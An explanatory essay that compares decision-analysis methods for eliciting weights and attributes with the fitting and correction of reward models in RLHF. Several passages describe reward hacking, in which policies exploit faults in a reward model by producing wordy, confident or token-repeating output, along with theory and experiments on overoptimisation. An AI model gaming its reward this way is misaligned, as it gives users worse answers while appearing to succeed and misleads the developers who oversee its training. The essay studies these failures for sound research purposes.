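# Lessons from decision analysis for letting humans correct fitted reward models

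## Utility functions, reward models and what it means to correct one

Decision analysis is a profession and a set of methods for helping people choose when several things matter or the outcome is uncertain. Ronald Howard of Stanford University coined the name in 1966, and in 1976 Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa published the book that extended the methods to decisions with conflicting objectives. An analyst asks a client what matters, turns the answers into a formula that gives every option a number, and shows the client what the formula implies. If the client objects to the result, the two of them go back and change something.

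Reward modelling comes from machine learning and is much younger than decision analysis. A developer who wants an AI system to write better answers asks people to compare pairs of answers, fits a model that reproduces their choices, and trains the system to write answers that score highly on the model. This fitted model, the reward model, stands in for what people want during training, much as the analyst's formula does in a decision. The people who made the comparisons rarely get to see the reward model or object to it. Analysts have spent half a century learning how their formulas go wrong and how clients can correct them. How much of that experience would carry over to reward models depends on how each kind of model is made, and the two differ more than their similar roles suggest.

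### The analyst and the client

Keeney, in *Decision Analysis*, calls the field "a formalization of common sense" for problems too complex to settle informally. The client is usually someone answerable for a decision. Phillips (2025), in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, looks back on more than fifty years of such work, including a project for Robb Wilmot, then head of Britain's largest computer company. Wilmot had £200 million to divide among alternatives to the mainframe. A few days after a group meeting had produced a model, he came back to try different judgements in it. Phillips typed in each change, Wilmot looked at the result, and if he disliked it they returned to the original. Eventually Wilmot told Phillips to close the computer because he now knew what to do. Phillips never found out what Wilmot decided and thinks it does not matter, because in his view the client owns both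 the problem and the solution.

*Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017) sets out a fairly standard order of work in nine steps, using a house purchase as its example. The buyer lists objectives and turns each into an attribute, which is something measurable on which to score the options. The attributes in the example are price, closeness to the city centre, whether the house has character, and floor area. Each attribute needs a range from the worst to the best level under consideration, such as £220,000 to £120,000 for price.

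The buyer next draws a value curve for each attribute, scoring the worst level 0, the best 100 and the others in between. Morton's buyer gives £180,000 a score of 50, so the first £40,000 off the top price is worth as much as the remaining £60,000. The buyer then sets weights, which show how much moving from worst to best on one attribute matters compared with the same move on another. The full drop in price gets a weight of 1, the move to the most central zone 0.85, the extra floor space 0.50 and character 0.30.

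The usual way to combine these numbers is the additive formula:

U(x) = Σ wᵢuᵢ(xᵢ)

Here x is an option and xᵢ is its level on attribute i. The curve uᵢ converts that level into a score, now on a scale from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. The attribute's weight is wᵢ, and Σ means adding up each weight times its score over all the attributes. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, scale the weights to lie between 0 and 1 and to sum to 1, so that an option with the worst level of every attribute scores 0 and one with the best level of every attribute scores 1. Adding is valid only if the trade-offs among some attributes do not depend on the levels of the others, which analysts can test.

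After this scaling, the house buyer's weights are roughly 0.38, 0.32, 0.19 and 0.11. A £180,000 house in the middle zone, with character and 600 square feet, scores 0.65. The next best of the five houses, which is also the most expensive and most central, scores 0.56.

Morton stresses that the work continues after the options are ranked. The analyst varies the numbers to see how the ranking changes. For example, the central house ranks first if closeness has a heavy weight, but a cheap house on the outskirts does if the weight is light. If the totals feel wrong, the client should ask whether an attribute is missing and whether the scores and weights are believable. Phillips stops when working on the model no longer gives the participants new intuitions about the problem. The exercise can take an hour or two, or several days of workshops. It can also grow very large. Smith and Dyer discuss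 a US Air Force study that used 134 attributes to compare 43 concepts for future systems.

### Value and utility

Strictly speaking, the house buyer's formula is a value function, because it ranks outcomes that are certain. Smith and Dyer give the example of a new doctor comparing cities, who scores San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. The order of the scores shows which cities she prefers and the gaps show how strongly, so moving from Boston to San Francisco is a bigger improvement for her than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (Dyer and Sarin, 1979) derives the conditions under which judgements about strength of preference yield an additive formula. Some economists distrust such judgements. Mark Machina wrote that if someone asked him to compare the strength of two preferences, he would ask what the question meant.

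A utility function, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined it, represents preferences over gambles. Abbas (2010) explains how to find one in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*. The analyst asks for the probability p at which the client is indifferent between having an outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The outcome's utility is p. The doctor might value Boston at 60, on a scale from 0 for Ann Arbor to 100 for San Francisco, but refuse to swap it for a 60 per cent chance of San Francisco and a 40 per cent chance of Ann Arbor. If she is indifferent only when the chance of San Francisco is 75 per cent, Boston's utility is 0.75.

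*An Empirical Examination of Multiple Objective Risk Attitudes* measured value functions and utility functions in the same people and found that they were not equivalent. Morton adds that many people find questions about gambles confusing or irrelevant, which is one reason to use value functions when nothing is uncertain. Computer scientists tend to call both "utility", which does little harm as long as no gamble is involved.

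### From preference labels to a reward model

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model, a system that generates text, to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and score, to make the language model produce outputs that the reward model scores higher. The language model being trained is called the policy.

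Developers fit reward models to preference labels, each of which records one person's judgement that one output is better than another. An annotator reads a user's request and two outputs, ideally from a recent version of the model in training, and marks a preference, often on a scale of five or eight points. Decision analysts take great trouble to elicit strength of preference, but most developers of reward models discard it and keep only the direction, even when annotators supply both. Meta used the strength when it fitted the reward models for Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk.

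The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number r for each request and output. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical treatment of paired comparisons, links these numbers to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores mean even odds. A gap of 1.1 means odds of about three to one, and a gap of 3 means that A wins about 95 times in 100. Only the gaps matter, so adding 10 to every score would not change any probability. To fit the model, a computer adjusts the network's parameters to make the annotators' choices, taken together, as probable as possible. In practice it minimises the average of −log P over all the labels. A label that the current scores give a 95 per cent chance contributes about 0.05, while one with a 5 per cent chance contributes about 3, so surprising labels influence the fit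 most.

A gap in r therefore measures how predictably people choose A over B, not how much better A is. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, so the gap will be wide even though the improvement is slight.

A second mismatch comes from the distinction between value and utility. Annotators compare outputs that they can read in full, so they face no gamble. The policy, however, draws each output at random from the many it might produce, and training raises the average score of those draws, which treats r as a utility function. Whether a policy that alternates between excellent and poor answers scores higher on average than a steadily decent one therefore depends on gaps in r that nobody elicited as an attitude to risk. Lambert notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem justifies building such functions in theory, but that human feedback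 strains several of its assumptions.

### An assistant's answers: accuracy and length

Suppose a company's assistant answers factual questions and only two attributes matter, accuracy and length. Accuracy is the share of an answer's factual claims that are correct, and ranges from 60 to 100 per cent. Length is measured in words, and because readers want no padding, it ranges from 500 at worst to 100 at best. One answer takes 450 words and gets every claim right. Another takes 150 words and gets one claim in ten wrong. An analyst would ask whoever is responsible for the assistant for curves and weights, and use them to calculate a score for each answer. A developer would show annotators many pairs like this one, and the reward model would pick up whatever trade-off between accuracy and brevity they had in mind, without anyone stating it.

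Real datasets come close to this. For *HelpSteer (2023)*, NVIDIA asked annotators to rate answers on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In its successor, *HelpSteer2 (2024)*, the correlation with overall helpfulness was 0.94 for correctness and only 0.06 for verbosity. These figures can't simply be read as weights, because they also depend on which answers the annotators saw. The correlation for coherence fell from 0.63 in the first dataset to 0.50 in the second, where stronger models had written the answers and most answers were coherent. The drop therefore doesn't imply that people cared less about coherence.

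### What there is to correct

Suppose the reward model in the example scores the 450-word answer higher even when the extra words are padding. One remedy is to revisit people's judgments, here the labels, by showing annotators the pairs again, letting them change their minds, and refitting the model. Another is to reconsider the attributes, since perhaps annotators chose long answers because they explained more, and explanation should be a separate attribute. A third is to change the weight on length or the shape of its curve, for example by giving no extra credit for shortening an answer below 200 words. A fourth is to keep the labels, attributes, weights and curves as they are and alter the fitted model directly, for instance by subtracting a little from the score for every extra word.

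For an analyst, correcting the client's answers and correcting the utility function are nearly the same act. In the house example, the 0.85 for closeness is the buyer's answer to a question, so a new answer changes the formula visibly and by a known amount. An analyst who changed the number without asking would be overruling the client. In a reward model, the labels are only evidence. The fitting procedure uses them to set an enormous number of parameters, none of which is an attribute or an attribute's weight. Changing one label has almost no effect, while changing thousands may have a large effect that is hard to predict.

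The kind of fault also matters. A reward model may fit its labels badly because it lacks the capacity to represent people's preferences or because it has overfitted the sample, and Lambert lists both among the sources of error. It may also faithfully reproduce labels that nobody would stand by on reflection, in which case refitting will reproduce the fault. Decision analysts have worked mainly on this second kind of fault, and their remedy needs the person who gave the answers to be present when the results come in. Phillips describes a company that had paid consultants to interview its staff, go away, build a model and return with slides showing the best course of action. The company told him that the consultants had not adequately tackled the underlying problem. Developers treat annotators in much the same way, collecting their labels and building a model without them, but they do not return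 to show them the results.

### Where the comparison may fail

A decision analysis has a client, who may be a group of people. Phillips describes a three-day meeting of about twenty managers, and another case in which board members disagreed about several of the numbers. His model showed that the conclusion would reverse only if three changes were made together, and no board member believed in all three. People in a room can settle such disagreements, and someone there is accountable for the outcome. Annotators usually have no such meeting. *Poolwise (2026)* puts the reliability of a single HelpSteer2 annotator, measured against the others, at 0.63 for correctness and 0.44 for verbosity, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Pooling their labels hides the disagreement, because the gap in r is the same whether seven in ten annotators firmly want the shorter answer or a single annotator wavers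 and picks it seven times in ten. Annotators also work to instructions that the developer wrote, and Lambert treats it as an open question whether they follow those or their own values. It is therefore not obvious whose approval would take the place of the client's.

A client spends hours with an analyst, but an annotator may judge a pair in seconds before moving on to the next. People often work out what they prefer while answering, and a quick answer leaves little time for that. Developers pay for more judgements rather than longer ones, and a small contract of around $500,000 buys about six weeks of weekly deliveries. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation (2026)* describes a method that falls between the two approaches. It learns one person's additive formula for allocating donor hearts from about 40 questions and lets the person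 explain each choice.

The house buyer can point to the weight on closeness and say that it is too high. Nobody can do this for length in a neural network, because the network contains no single number for it. Developers who train on several reward signals at once can reconsider the weights chosen for those signals, although each signal may be just as opaque. When OpenAI explained in May 2025 how a sycophantic update to ChatGPT had come about, it wrote that the set of signals "and their relative weighting" shape the resulting behaviour.

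The most serious difference may be in how the finished model is used. The house buyer uses it to rank five houses, so an error in a weight matters only if it changes which house comes first, and Morton observes that small imprecisions often make no difference. A reward model is used to train a policy that can produce any text, and training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, including kinds of output that no annotator saw. Reward hacking occurs when a policy gains a high score through faults in the reward model rather than through better output. Lambert's examples include unhelpful answers that are wordy and sound confident, and the repetition of rare word fragments that happen to raise the score.

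Researchers at Anthropic showed the effect by splitting a set of preference labels in half and fitting a reward model to each half. They trained a policy on one reward model and scored its outputs with both. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model no longer raised scores on the second. Developers restrain the search by subtracting a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from its initial version. The penalty limits how far a policy can exploit a fault but doesn't remove the fault, and a newly corrected reward model is exposed to the same search again.

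## Which considerations the model includes, and whether they can be added up

In the example of the assistant, the formula added two attributes, accuracy and length. An analyst would question both the choice of attributes and the decision to add them before asking for any weights. The client may care about attributes the formula omits, and adding gives wrong results when the value of one attribute depends on the level of another.

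### From objectives to attributes

Morton suggests helping a client list objectives by asking what would distinguish a good choice from a bad one. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) describes how Keeney did this for a software company that the disc-drive maker Seagate was assembling from about a dozen acquisitions. He interviewed twelve executives for about an hour each, first letting them talk freely about their hopes and plans, then asking about matters they had barely mentioned, such as customers, society and their own careers.

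The analyst then separates ends from means. More knowledge is only a means for a student who wants a pay rise, but an end for one who enjoys knowing things. The analyst should score options only on ends, because scoring a means as well counts the same benefit twice. Abbas offers a test in which a buyer compares two houses that are alike in everything, including total cost, except how much of that cost is maintenance. A buyer who is indifferent between them should not score maintenance separately, while one who would enjoy telling friends about the low upkeep should. A developer could apply the same test to citations by asking whether it matters which of two answers has more of them when both are equally accurate and equally easy to check.

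Each end needs an attribute to measure it. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* lists five desirable properties: an attribute should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. Some attributes have a natural unit, such as pounds for cost. Others need a constructed scale, such as HelpSteer's five-point ratings. Sometimes the analyst settles for a proxy, which measures the end indirectly.

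Annotators usually work with attributes that someone else chose. *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* deals with decision makers in the same position, who name the objectives they care about and build a model that predicts performance on each one from the given attributes. An annotator with a verbosity scale could likewise name the objective that verbosity harms, such as saving the reader time.

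### What people leave out

Bond and colleagues ran three studies of how completely people can list their own objectives. Participants wrote down everything that mattered to them in a decision they knew well. They then read a master list of about thirty possible objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them, and marked which of those matched something they had already written.

In the first study, 62 business students considered which business school to choose. On average, they ticked 13.6 objectives, having written down 6.0 of them earlier and missed the other 7.6. Seventy-one per cent had missed at least one of the five they ranked highest. In the second study, 70 executive students ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Thirty-five per cent had missed the one they ranked first.

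The third study used a decision the participants were actually facing. Twenty-eight students looking for summer internships had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder partway through. On average, they still missed 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. On a nine-point scale of importance, they rated the missed objectives 6.8 and the ones they had written 7.4. An objective that few people had ticked, included for comparison, was rated 4.7.

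People may tick items on a list just because they sound sensible. Bond and colleagues reply that participants were anonymous and unlikely to rate items as important if they had ticked them only to lengthen their lists. Overlap between the items is a bigger worry. The internship list contains both "enhances my resume" and "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers", and the researchers did not try to separate means from ends. Participants could match one written objective to several on the list, which reduces the problem, but "half" is probably still too high an estimate of the share of distinct ends people overlook.

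The Seagate interviews did not use a ready-made list of objectives. Together the executives named 39 specific objectives, but each had named only about 14, or 36 per cent. When the managers saw the combined list, they agreed that it represented what the company wanted.

As Bond and colleagues acknowledge, none of this directly shows that incomplete lists lead to worse decisions. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, cite a simulation in which omitting more objectives did more harm.

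Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, looked for prompts that would help people find objectives they had left out. In their largest experiment, 295 business students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship and then received one of six prompts. Five of the prompts began by warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first, that the missing ones are just as important, and that most people can find more.

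| Request | Objectives added, on average |
|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed (no warning) | 0.55 |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 |
| Warning, then add any more under four category headings | 3.56 |

Simply asking students to review their lists had almost no effect, and four in five of those asked added nothing. The warning accounted for most of the increase in added objectives. Across the experiment, students rated the added objectives about as highly as their original ones, 7.23 against 7.28. However, the table shows the number of lines written, and some lines will repeat an earlier idea in new words. In a smaller experiment with doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic, 4.5 added lines corresponded to only 2.9 new items on the master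 list.

Students who saw four sample objectives before they began missed more items on the master list (10.8) than students who started with a blank page (7.9). Bond and colleagues suggest that the examples anchored people's thinking. They advise group members to work alone first, try to double their own lists, and only then meet and combine them.

### When a stand-in gets too much weight

A model can cover every end that matters and still go wrong if its attributes are poor substitutes for those ends. In *Preferences for Proxy Attributes*, Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues (1987) asked people to assess pollution controls. One set of questions used the cost of control and the amount of illness that pollution caused as attributes. The other set replaced illness with the level of emissions. Nearly everyone gave emissions more weight than their own answers about illness justified, and in a simulated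 policy decision the error was expensive.

The best-fitting explanation was that people weighted attributes by their general sense of what matters. Someone who believes health matters more than money will put a heavy weight on emissions, even if the whole range of emissions under discussion would hardly change how many people fall ill. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt advise analysts to avoid proxies where they can, and otherwise to model how the proxy affects the real objective and ask for a weight on the objective.

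This matters most to anyone who writes down criteria and assigns them points. A developer who cares about accuracy may give "cites at least three sources" a large number of points without asking how much three citations improve accuracy. The experiment tested stated weights, so it is weaker evidence about annotators who choose between whole answers. Those annotators may also rely on proxies, but because they often can't check qualities such as accuracy directly.

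### When adding is allowed

The condition for adding up attributes is called preferential independence. It requires that trade-offs among some attributes not depend on the levels of the rest. Suppose the assistant's answers have a third attribute, whether they list their sources, and a client is indifferent between 450 words with every claim right and 150 words with nine claims in ten right when both answers list sources. The analyst then asks whether the client would still be indifferent if neither answer listed its sources. If the client now prefers the longer answer, because errors would be harder to catch, the client's preferences fail the test. Smith and Dyer state that, with three or more attributes, an additive formula for the client's ranking exists if and only if every group of attributes passes this test against the others.

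With only two attributes, there is no third to hold fixed, so the theory needs a further condition. Morton explains one in which a client who is indifferent between the options in each of three pairs must also be indifferent between those in a fourth pair built from the same differences. A house buyer might violate this condition by valuing extra space in a cheap house, which would leave money for parties, but not in an expensive one, where the space would only mean more cleaning.

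Passing the test does not guarantee that separately collected ratings can be added up. Smith and Dyer imagine a person whose value for a life is the quality of health, times the square root of the number of years, times a function of yearly consumption. This person passes because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. But if an analyst asks which level of health is halfway in value between 0.2 and 1.0, the natural answer is 0.6, while the additive formula, which uses logarithms, requires about 0.45. An analyst who builds each curve from the natural answers and adds the curves may therefore rank lives wrongly. The same could happen to a developer who collects a separate rating for each attribute and adds the ratings.

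For gambles the corresponding condition is utility independence, which holds when a client's choices among gambles on one attribute do not change with the fixed level of the other. If it holds in both directions, the utility of two attributes takes this form:

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

As before, u₁ and u₂ run from 0 to 1. The constant k₁ is the utility of having the best level of the first attribute with the worst of the second, and k₂ is the utility of the reverse. If k₁ and k₂ sum to 1, the last term is zero and the formula is additive. If they are 0.3 and 0.2, half the utility comes only from having both attributes at their best. If they sum to more than 1, each attribute partly makes up for a lack of the other. Abbas gives a version for any number of attributes, in which every combination of attributes may have its own constant.

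### A confident tone

A confident tone makes a correct answer better and a wrong one worse. Suppose a reader values a confident correct answer at 1, a hesitant correct one at 0.7, a hesitant wrong one at 0.3 and a confident wrong one at 0. The two attributes are correctness and tone, with confident defined as the better tone.

In an additive formula, changing the tone from hesitant to confident adds k₂ to the score whether the answer is right or wrong. The reader needs it to add 0.3 in one case and subtract 0.3 in the other, so no single value of k₂ fits both cases.

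The form with the product term is more flexible because the effect of tone can vary with correctness. Switching to a confident tone adds k₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁, which is k₂ for a wrong answer and 1 − k₁ for a correct one. Both constants are utilities between 0 and 1, so neither amount can be negative. Confidence can therefore help correct answers more than wrong ones, but it can't hurt wrong ones. One could reproduce the four numbers by shifting the scale and using a negative k₂, but Abbas's derivation of the formula would no longer apply. It assumes that the better level of each attribute stays better whatever the levels of the others, and here confidence is better only when the answer is correct.

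An analyst would respond by changing the attribute. Abbas mentions that Keeney reformulated attributes in this way to make them depend less on one another, and gives his own example, a formula for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The best thickness of peanut butter depends on the thickness of the jelly, so the formula includes the ratio between them as an attribute. For the assistant, the natural choice is calibration, or how well the confidence an answer expresses matches its likelihood of being right. A confident correct answer and a hesitant wrong one both score well on calibration, and better calibration improves an answer whether it is right or wrong. With a weight of 0.7 on correctness and 0.3 on calibration, simple addition gives the reader's four values exactly.

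If the reader instead valued the hesitant wrong answer at 0.5, calibration would be worth 0.5 when the answer is wrong and 0.3 when it is right. Addition would fail again, but the product form would fit, with k₁ = 0.7, k₂ = 0.5 and a coefficient of −0.2 on the product.

Calibration, the new attribute, is harder to measure than tone. Strictly, it is a property of a set of answers, in which about 80 per cent of the claims made with 80 per cent confidence should be true. For a single claim, a developer can use the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome as a penalty, counting true as 1 and false as 0. A claim made with 90 per cent confidence then gets a penalty of 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false. Both measures require somebody to find out whether the claims are true, whereas anyone can recognise the tone.

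### Where reward models get their attributes

Some developers have annotators label attributes directly, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained one model to predict 19 such ratings drawn from several datasets. A small second network sets the weight of each rating based on the user's request, so safety can count for more in one conversation and correctness in another. But two answers to the same request still get the same weights. If correctness and confident tone were two of the ratings, the weighting could not reward confidence in a correct answer and penalize it in an incorrect one.

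Other developers write rubrics, which are lists of criteria with points attached. For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI had 262 physicians write criteria for judging replies in 5,000 conversations about health. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the maximum possible. This formula is additive, but a single criterion can include an interaction. For example, "States a wrong dose without any hedge" deducts points for a combination, much as a decision analyst would have advised.

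*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares adding up a rubric's points with giving the whole rubric to a language model and asking for one overall score. The overall score worked better in training. That would make sense if the criteria interact, but the way the language model combines them is then as hard to inspect as any other reward model.

A developer can also look for attributes in existing preference data. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo and colleagues (2025) subtracted the numbers for the rejected answer from those for the preferred answer in each pair. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences varied most, and treated each direction as a separate reward. To name a direction, someone has to inspect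 the answers that score high and low on it, and it may not correspond to anything a person would call an objective.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) goes further towards readable attributes. Movva, Milli and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired answers, then had a language model describe its features in words. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents each input using only a few active features. Across seven datasets, a small number of features accounted for most of what an ordinary reward model could predict. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while annotators in two other datasets disliked them. Users of the comparison site LMArena tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. A list produced this way is reliable only if the descriptions match the features, but it is much more likely to surprise the developer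 than a list the developer wrote.

No extraction method can find a consideration if the sampled answers never differed on it or annotators could not see it. For example, if every answer in the data was polite, politeness will be missing from the results however much people value it.

### What optimisation does to an omitted attribute

When a house buyer forgets an attribute, the five houses stay the same, but a policy in training can change the level of an attribute that its reward leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gave an early theoretical account of how this happens. In its model, a person's utility rises with each of several attributes, limited resources force trade-offs among them, and the reward includes only some of them. An optimiser increases the reward step by step. Once it has used up the spare resources, it can increase the reward further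 only by reducing the attributes that the reward leaves out.

When a reward omits something a person values, optimising it can lower that person's utility without limit. Let two attributes, a and b, share ten units of effort, let the person's utility be ln a + ln b, and let the reward include only a. An even split gives a utility of 3.2. At 9.9 units for a and 0.1 for b, utility is about zero, and at 9.999 and 0.001 it is −4.6. As b approaches zero, utility keeps falling without limit while the reward keeps rising. If utility were √a + √b instead, the loss would be bounded, because utility would fall only from 4.5 at the even split to 3.2 with nothing left for b. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive necessary and sufficient conditions for unlimited loss and show two ways to avoid it. The optimiser can hold the omitted attributes where they are, or the person can keep revising the reward during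 optimisation, which is close to what an analyst and a client do.

Later theory considered any mismatch between a reward and what people want, not only missing attributes. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues (2022) call a pair of reward functions unhackable if raising the expected score on one can never lower it on the other. They proved that when a policy may be any mixture of behaviours, a pair is unhackable only in trivial cases, such as when one function is constant or both rank all policies identically. Adding a few attributes to a reward function therefore doesn't guarantee that improving its score won't reduce the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, studies rewards that correlate well with the true reward on an initial policy's behaviour but stop doing so under optimisation. It derives a penalty for moving away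 from the initial policy that guarantees a minimum level of true reward.

How far the 2020 result applies to written answers depends on whether their attributes compete. Completeness clearly competes with brevity, but accuracy and politeness mostly don't compete, so a policy can improve one without affecting the other. The theorem also assumes that the reward model omits some attributes entirely, which is seldom true of a fitted model because the labels usually contain some information about them.

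### Rubric writers, and the objection from neural networks

The evidence on omission seems to apply fairly directly to rubric writers, who also have to list what matters from scratch. It would take little effort to have several people write criteria alone, warn them that first lists are usually about half complete, ask each to double their list, and then merge the results. Showing them sample criteria at the start, a natural way to explain the task, might narrow what they produce. In the experiments, however, people listed objectives for their own decisions, while rubric writers often have to guess what would matter to someone else. Longer lists also bring duplicates, and splitting one objective into several criteria tends to increase its total weight.

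Testing independence takes more work, because ten criteria make 45 pairs, which is too many to interview a physician about. But a writer can find the suspicious criteria by asking, for each one, whether any answer would be better without it. "Sounds confident" and "gives a specific dose" clearly fail this test, so each needs a condition attached or a better attribute in its place.

A developer might object that a neural reward model makes all this unnecessary, because it needs no list of attributes and can represent the reversal in the confident-tone example without any redefinition. Annotators who compare whole answers may also avoid some of the omissions that Bond and colleagues found, because seeing two different answers can remind them of considerations they would not have thought to list. Keeney recommends looking at the pros and cons of particular alternatives for the same reason.

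The objection is right about what a network can represent, but what the network learns depends on the labels. Annotators who don't check the facts will prefer the confident answer whether it is right or wrong, and a network fitted to their labels will do the same. A developer can test for this by writing a correct and a wrong answer to the same question, each in a confident and a hesitant version, and checking whether the confident wrong answer scores higher than the hesitant wrong one. The test uses only the reward model's scores, but someone has to think of tone and correctness before they can write the answers.

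## Trade-off weights and the errors people make in stating them

Once a client has settled on attributes that can be added up, the analyst needs a weight for each. If the analyst just asks how important an attribute is, the answer may not mean anything definite. In *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen (1998) gives the example of a job seeker whose most important goal is to maximise salary, but who would still turn down a job that paid ten Finnish marks more and was otherwise worse. The choice depends on how much the salaries on offer differ, which the job seeker's general attitude to money doesn't capture.

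The question "How important is accuracy?" has the same defect. Nearly everyone thinks truth matters more than brevity, but a developer can't use that to decide whether one more point of accuracy justifies 60 more words. A weight measures the value of moving an attribute from its worst level to its best, so it means nothing until somebody specifies those two levels.

### Ranges and words per point

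In the example of the assistant's answers, suppose accuracy still runs from 60 to 100 per cent, but length now runs from 800 words at worst to 200 at best. If both value curves are straight lines and the client's weights are 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for length, each percentage point of accuracy adds 0.8/40, or 0.02, to an answer's score. Each word saved adds 0.2/600, or about 0.00033. One percentage point of accuracy is therefore worth as much as saving 60 words.

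Now suppose the assistant improves until every answer under consideration is at least 90 per cent accurate. The client's preferences haven't changed, so a point of accuracy is still worth 60 words. But the accuracy range is now ten points, worth 600 words, which is the same as the range of length. The two weights must therefore both be 0.5.

A client who repeats the weights 0.8 and 0.2 because accuracy matters as much as before unknowingly changes the exchange rate between accuracy and length. Each percentage point of accuracy now adds 0.08 to the score and is worth 240 words. With these weights, a 700-word answer at 97 per cent beats a 300-word answer at 95 per cent. At the client's real rate of 60 words a point, the two extra points justify only 120 of the 400 extra words.

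### From importance ratings to trade-off questions

In direct rating, the client rates each attribute's importance, perhaps from 0 to 100, and the analyst divides each rating by the total. The method is quick and doesn't require the client to think about the attributes' ranges.

Swing weighting includes each attribute's range in the question. The analyst describes an answer at the worst level on both attributes, 60 per cent accurate and 800 words long, and asks which attribute the client would move to its best level if only one could change. The client picks accuracy, and the analyst gives that change, or swing, 100 points. The analyst then asks how many points the other swing, from 800 words to 200, is worth by comparison. If the client says 25, the weights are 100/125 and 25/125, or 0.8 and 0.2.

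The analyst can also find the weights without ratings, by asking a trade-off question. The client considers an answer that is 60 per cent accurate and 200 words long, and says how accurate an 800-word answer would need to be to match it. Suppose the client says 70 per cent. The move from 60 to 70 covers a quarter of the accuracy range, so it scores 0.25 if the accuracy curve is straight. The full swing in length is worth the same to the client, so length has a quarter of the weight of accuracy. Since the weights sum to 1, they are again 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for length. With more attributes, the analyst usually compares each of the others with the most important one, so five attributes need four such indifference points.

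The straight curves were an assumption, and midvalue splitting can replace them with the client's own. For length, the analyst might suggest 500 words and ask whether cutting an answer from 800 to 500 is worth as much as cutting it from 500 to 200. The client can compare the cuts by considering how much accuracy they would give up for each. A client who finds very long answers especially tiresome will say the first cut is worth more. The analyst then tries higher numbers until the two cuts are equally valuable, say at 600 words, and gives that length a score of 0.5. Splitting each half the same way gives the lengths that score 0.25 and 0.75. As a check, the analyst asks whether moving from the 0.25 level to the midpoint is worth as much as moving from the midpoint to the 0.75 level, and the client revises the midpoint if it isn't.

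When the value function is curved, the exchange rate between words and accuracy is no longer constant. With the same weights and a midpoint at 600 words, cutting from 800 to 600 words is worth 0.1, or five points of accuracy, which is 40 words a point. Cutting from 600 to 200 words is also worth five points, but the rate is 80 words a point.

### Weights that ignore the range

Two experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) tested whether people adjust an attribute's weight when its range changes. Other things being equal, a wider range should get a larger weight. Direct importance ratings did not change with the range. Swing and trade-off weights did, but by less than they should have.

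Partial adjustment can leave a large error. If the client in the example moves the weight on accuracy only halfway to its correct value, from 0.8 to 0.65, the new weights make a point of accuracy worth about 111 words, still nearly twice the true rate.

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend making the ranges explicit, using swing or trade-off questions, and checking one procedure's answers against another's. The 1995 experiments in effect tested the first two recommendations, and suggest that they reduce the error but don't eliminate it. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, cite evidence that teaching participants about the problem also helps.

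### Splitting an attribute and arranging a list

People also tend to give a concern more weight when it is listed as several parts. Of the fifteen experimental studies in Marttunen and colleagues' review, five dealt mainly with this splitting bias, and all five found it. It appeared even when researchers had told participants to avoid it.

In Pöyhönen's explanation, people often use numbers only to show the order of their preferences, and the analyst then scales the numbers to sum to 1. For example, a client might always give the top attribute 100 points and each one after it ten fewer. If she gives accuracy 100 and brevity 90, accuracy has 53 per cent of the weight. If the analyst then divides accuracy into correct facts and correct reasoning, she gives those 100 and 90 and brevity 80, so the two accuracy items together have 70 per cent, even though her preferences have not changed.

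Montibeller and von Winterfeldt advise analysts to elicit weights hierarchically, first for the main branches of a list and then within each branch. They also suggest asking for ratios between attributes instead of points. Weighting the branches first keeps a branch's total from growing just because it has more items, but it can give too much weight to each item in a short branch. Suppose a client divides the weight equally between accuracy, which has five items, and style, which has two. With equal shares inside each branch, every accuracy item gets 0.10 and every style item 0.25, so a friendly closing line could count two and a half times as much as a correct dose.

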